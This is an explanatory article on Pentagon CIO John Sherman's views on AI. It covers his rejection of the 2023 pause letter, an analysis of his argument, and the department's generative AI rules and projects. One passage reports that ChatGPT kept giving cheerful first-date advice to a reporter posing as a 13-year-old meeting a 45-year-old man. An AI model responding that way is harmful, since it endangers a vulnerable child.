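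Leslie Beavers, Sherman's principal deputy, became acting CIO. In 2025 the duties passed to Katie Arrington, the department's chief information security officer, who performed them until the Senate confirmed a permanent successor, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Kirsten Davies sworn in as Pentagon CIO* (2026). The Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies, a cybersecurity executive, on 18 December 2025, and she took office five days later, according to CDO Magazine's *Kirsten Davies Sworn In as US Department of Defense CIO* (2026). By then the department had gone almost 18 months without a confirmed CIO.

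In July 2026, Davies told Graham (2026), in *Seizing the digital advantage at DOD*, that the CIO's office was moving away from its traditional role as a back-end policy shop and becoming a more forward-leaning strategic unit. On 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump chose her to lead the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government, according to the White House's *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026). Rozen (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House national cyber director after tech outages* that she was temporarily replacing Sean Cairncross, who had been fired. She had been the Pentagon's CIO for 11 months.

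The CDAO's reporting line had also changed in August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees the department's development of new technology. Under Hicks's arrangement, the office's head had reported directly to the deputy secretary.

The move itself left Sherman's 2022 division of work in place, with networks, cloud and cybersecurity under the CIO and AI under the CDAO. But the two heads were no longer near-equals, because the CIO still reported directly to the Secretary while the chief digital and AI officer now reported through an under secretary. A serious dispute over shared infrastructure would probably be between the CIO and Michael, who has far more money and staff than the CDAO had alone.

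The new arrangement may help AI projects, since Michael's organisation also builds and tests prototypes. It suits the CDAO's routine data work less well, because tasks such as keeping Advana's financial and management records usable have little to do with research.

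## What did he say about AI and generative AI?

Sherman mostly discussed AI as a tool for defending networks. His best-known remarks on AI came in May 2023, when he twice rejected a proposed six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. By then Martell's office was responsible for AI policy, which is probably why Sherman said fairly little about it.

### AI for defending networks

On 8 June 2022, three days after Martell started his job, he and Sherman held a public conversation at the department's Digital and AI Symposium. Sherman said AI would help the department "get even better as we employ zero trust", according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit. He also expected it to matter in satellite communications and command and control. He said commands would need it for different problems, such as criminal networks in Latin America or the threat from China in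 the Pacific.

At the House hearing of 9 March 2023, Representative Pat Fallon asked Sherman for specifics on how he was using AI to find weaknesses before attackers did. Sherman named one main use, a "big data platform" that brings together information about activity on the department's networks. He said "AI is just part of this" and moved on to intelligence about Chinese and Russian hackers and to zero trust. The Potomac Officers Club's *AI Could Improve DOD’s Information Network Security, CIO Says* reports that he told a Senate hearing the same year that the department already used AI to plan aircraft maintenance.

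None of these uses required generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other media in response to a prompt. That subject came up in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT had made generative AI popular and a group of researchers and executives had asked its developers to pause.

### What the pause letter asked for

The request came in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

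The signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance.

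Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of total computation, because that is a rough measure of a model's power.

### Sherman's case against a pause

Sherman responded on 3 May at TechNet Cyber, a military technology conference in Baltimore. "If we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas," he said, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO*. Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, the head of DISA, made the same point to reporters there, according to MeriTalk.

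Three weeks later, on 24 May, Sherman was blunter at the GEOINT Symposium, an intelligence conference in St. Louis. *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) quotes him as saying that some people had advocated "taking a knee for six months". He answered, "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community."

This answer does not quite address the proposal, which asked labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4. The Pentagon had at least 685 AI projects in early 2021, in areas such as vehicle navigation and maintenance, and probably none would have had to stop. A pause would have affected the department mainly by delaying its suppliers' next generation of commercial models.

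Sherman's argument, with its unstated steps filled in, runs roughly as follows:

1. If the United States paused, its rivals would carry on.
2. They would use the time to overtake it.
3. Losing the lead in AI would harm American security.
4. Therefore the United States must keep developing AI.

The letter proposed a pause by every key actor, including any in China, not just the United States. The claim that rivals would carry on would not apply to such a pause. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has one speaker who keeps proposing a mutual agreement with China and another who keeps objecting to a unilateral pause.

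Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* reports that Sherman also had a reply to this, suggesting that a global halt would be virtually impossible to implement. This is a better argument than his point about adversaries, because a mutual pause that nobody can check might become a unilateral one. But the published accounts don't explain why he thought so.

The letter demanded verification but didn't explain how it would work. Some later proposals were more specific. In one, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, governments would monitor high-performance chips at home and ban their export to countries that stayed outside the agreement. That might work against a country that depends on imported chips, but less well against one that can make its own.

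The institute also said six months was too short for anyone to catch up, while Martell said in Baltimore that the United States would lose its leadership if it stopped for that long. Neither offered much evidence. The institute's position is also weak because the pause proposed in the letter was for "at least" six months, and the institute conceded that the governance work would take longer. A pause that lasted until this work was finished would give a rival outside the agreement much more time to catch up.

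On the harm from losing the lead, the institute argued that nobody "wins" by building a powerful system that may be uncontrollable. Sherman doesn't seem to have addressed this. Martell himself told Congress in March 2024 that it was "fundamentally flawed" to think that whichever country had AI would win, and advised comparing the two sides one use at a time. He still thought adversaries' progress in particular uses was worrying.

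Sherman's case against an American pause was strong, but his case against the pause proposed in the letter was weak unless verification really was impossible.

The six months passed without a pause, but the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed to hearings in Congress and a stronger draft AI law in the European Union. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a later letter from the institute, with over 50,000 signatories, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it.

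### What he meant by "mindful"

Sherman's alternative to a pause was to be "mindful", a word he used in Baltimore while calling the progress exciting and urging officials to "lean into it". He also said that for decisions with real consequences the department should "not just drink the Kool-Aid". He seems to have meant that the department should keep adopting AI but be sceptical of the claims made for it.

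The only specific safeguards Sherman mentions in the published accounts are better data management and better cybersecurity. These are useful but do little to stop a system from giving an authorised user a confident wrong answer. In St. Louis he added that the United States, unlike China and Russia, would use AI responsibly and in keeping with democratic values, but he didn't say which uses this would rule out.

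Martell opposed the pause too, but he was much more worried. "I'm scared to death," he told the Baltimore audience. He feared that people would trust generative AI too much before its makers had built in safeguards and given users a way to validate it, not that machines would rise up. Because the systems write fluently, people take them for authorities and act on what they read.

He gave the example of a reporter who had posed as a girl and asked ChatGPT for advice about a first date. ChatGPT kept giving cheerful advice after the reporter claimed to be 13 and said the date was with a 45-year-old man.

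Martell's working rule by the House hearing of 22 March 2024 was that the danger of generative AI depends on how hard its output is to check. An expert who asks for a first draft can usually spot the mistakes, but a novice who uses the system in place of an expert often can't. Representative Matt Gaetz objected that he saw many novices performing like experts with these tools, and said he used one chatbot to check another. Martell said he was happy with any use where checking was easy.

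His 2023 claim that language models do not reason looks dated now. The rule about checking holds up better, because a more capable system can produce work that fewer people can check.

### Sherman's last remarks in office

Sherman said almost nothing about AI aloud at the March 2024 hearing, but he said more in his written answers afterwards, which the House Armed Services Committee printed. He told Representative Dale Strong that AI initiatives were "still primarily narrow" but would one day become more demanding, and that a tight budget required measured investment in computing power. Skinner sounded more urgent in his answer to the same question, saying that generative AI in particular was increasing demand and that the available computing power was already insufficient.

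Strong also asked about AI in cybersecurity. Sherman's deputy David McKeown had recently told contractors that nobody in industry had brought him a cyber protection programme that used AI, but Strong said he knew of several companies developing such technology in his home town. The department apparently had few results to show 21 months after Sherman had said that AI would improve zero trust.

Sherman gave a better example from supply chains. The department had hired companies that use AI to trace where its suppliers' products come from. One of them, Exiger, was using a tool called Karambit.ai to help examine the source code of an American firm that supplies critical software to the Pentagon. The firm had written code in a "country of concern" for more than a decade and had asked for the check.

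In his June 2024 exit interview with DefenseScoop, Sherman talked about cloud computing, zero trust, slow computers and outdated equipment. The published interview contains no remark from him about AI.

### Who wrote the rules on generative AI?

The department's main rules on generative AI during Sherman's tenure came from the CDAO. On 10 August 2023 Hicks announced Task Force Lima, a temporary group that would test the technology and recommend how to use it. Her memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), put the CDAO in charge and listed the CIO among five offices that would work closely with it. The CIO was to contribute in his usual fields, such as information systems and cybersecurity.

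Later that year the CDAO issued interim guidance at Martell's direction. The department did not publish it, but a spokesperson described its main points in DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*. Under the guidance, Pentagon organisations should assess and document the risks of each use rather than ban the tools outright. Staff could not enter classified or controlled information into public chatbots, and remained accountable for any decision they made with AI's help. The guidance also encouraged staff to label documents they had written with AI.

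The military services could set stricter rules. According to Errick, a Federal News Network reporter, a Space Force memo prohibited using generative AI for any work publication, even when the user entered only public information.

Sherman's office may also have issued rules specifically for generative AI before he left. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a CIO memorandum of 23 August 2023 among the rules that press officers must follow when they use AI. But it doesn't give the memorandum's subject, and the same list includes general rules on cybersecurity and privacy, so the memorandum may not be about generative AI.

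Task Force Lima identified nearly 200 possible uses for generative AI, according to CSIAC, and finished its work in December 2024, six months after Sherman's departure. The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) reports that false answers, security weaknesses and poor testing methods still limited where the department could use the technology. Even the most advanced trials were short of computing power. The CDAO was to lead all eight follow-on tasks, and the CIO was to support four, including security standards and faster approval of new software.

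By then the department was ready to adopt generative AI widely, after 16 months of study and experiments, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon domesticated the chatbot* (2024). That is more than twice as long as the pause Sherman had rejected. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Pentagon kept running trials throughout and the letter concerned training new models. Still, it suggests that a six-month delay in new commercial models would have set the department back less than he implied, because it was not yet ready to make full use of the existing ones.

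### GenAI.mil and the 2026 AI strategy

The Pentagon has since moved much faster. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI strategy that gave the CDAO seven "pace-setting projects". One is GenAI.mil, which offers generative AI to the department's staff. The Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the platform started with Google's Gemini, which staff may use for sensitive but unclassified data, and that the department planned to add other models for every classification level. Other projects would put AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, into command systems and office work.

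Sherman's successors have accepted his conclusion that AI development must continue. Their decision isn't evidence that his premises were right, because a government might build GenAI.mil simply to save its staff time. It also doesn't show whether China would have joined a pause in 2023.
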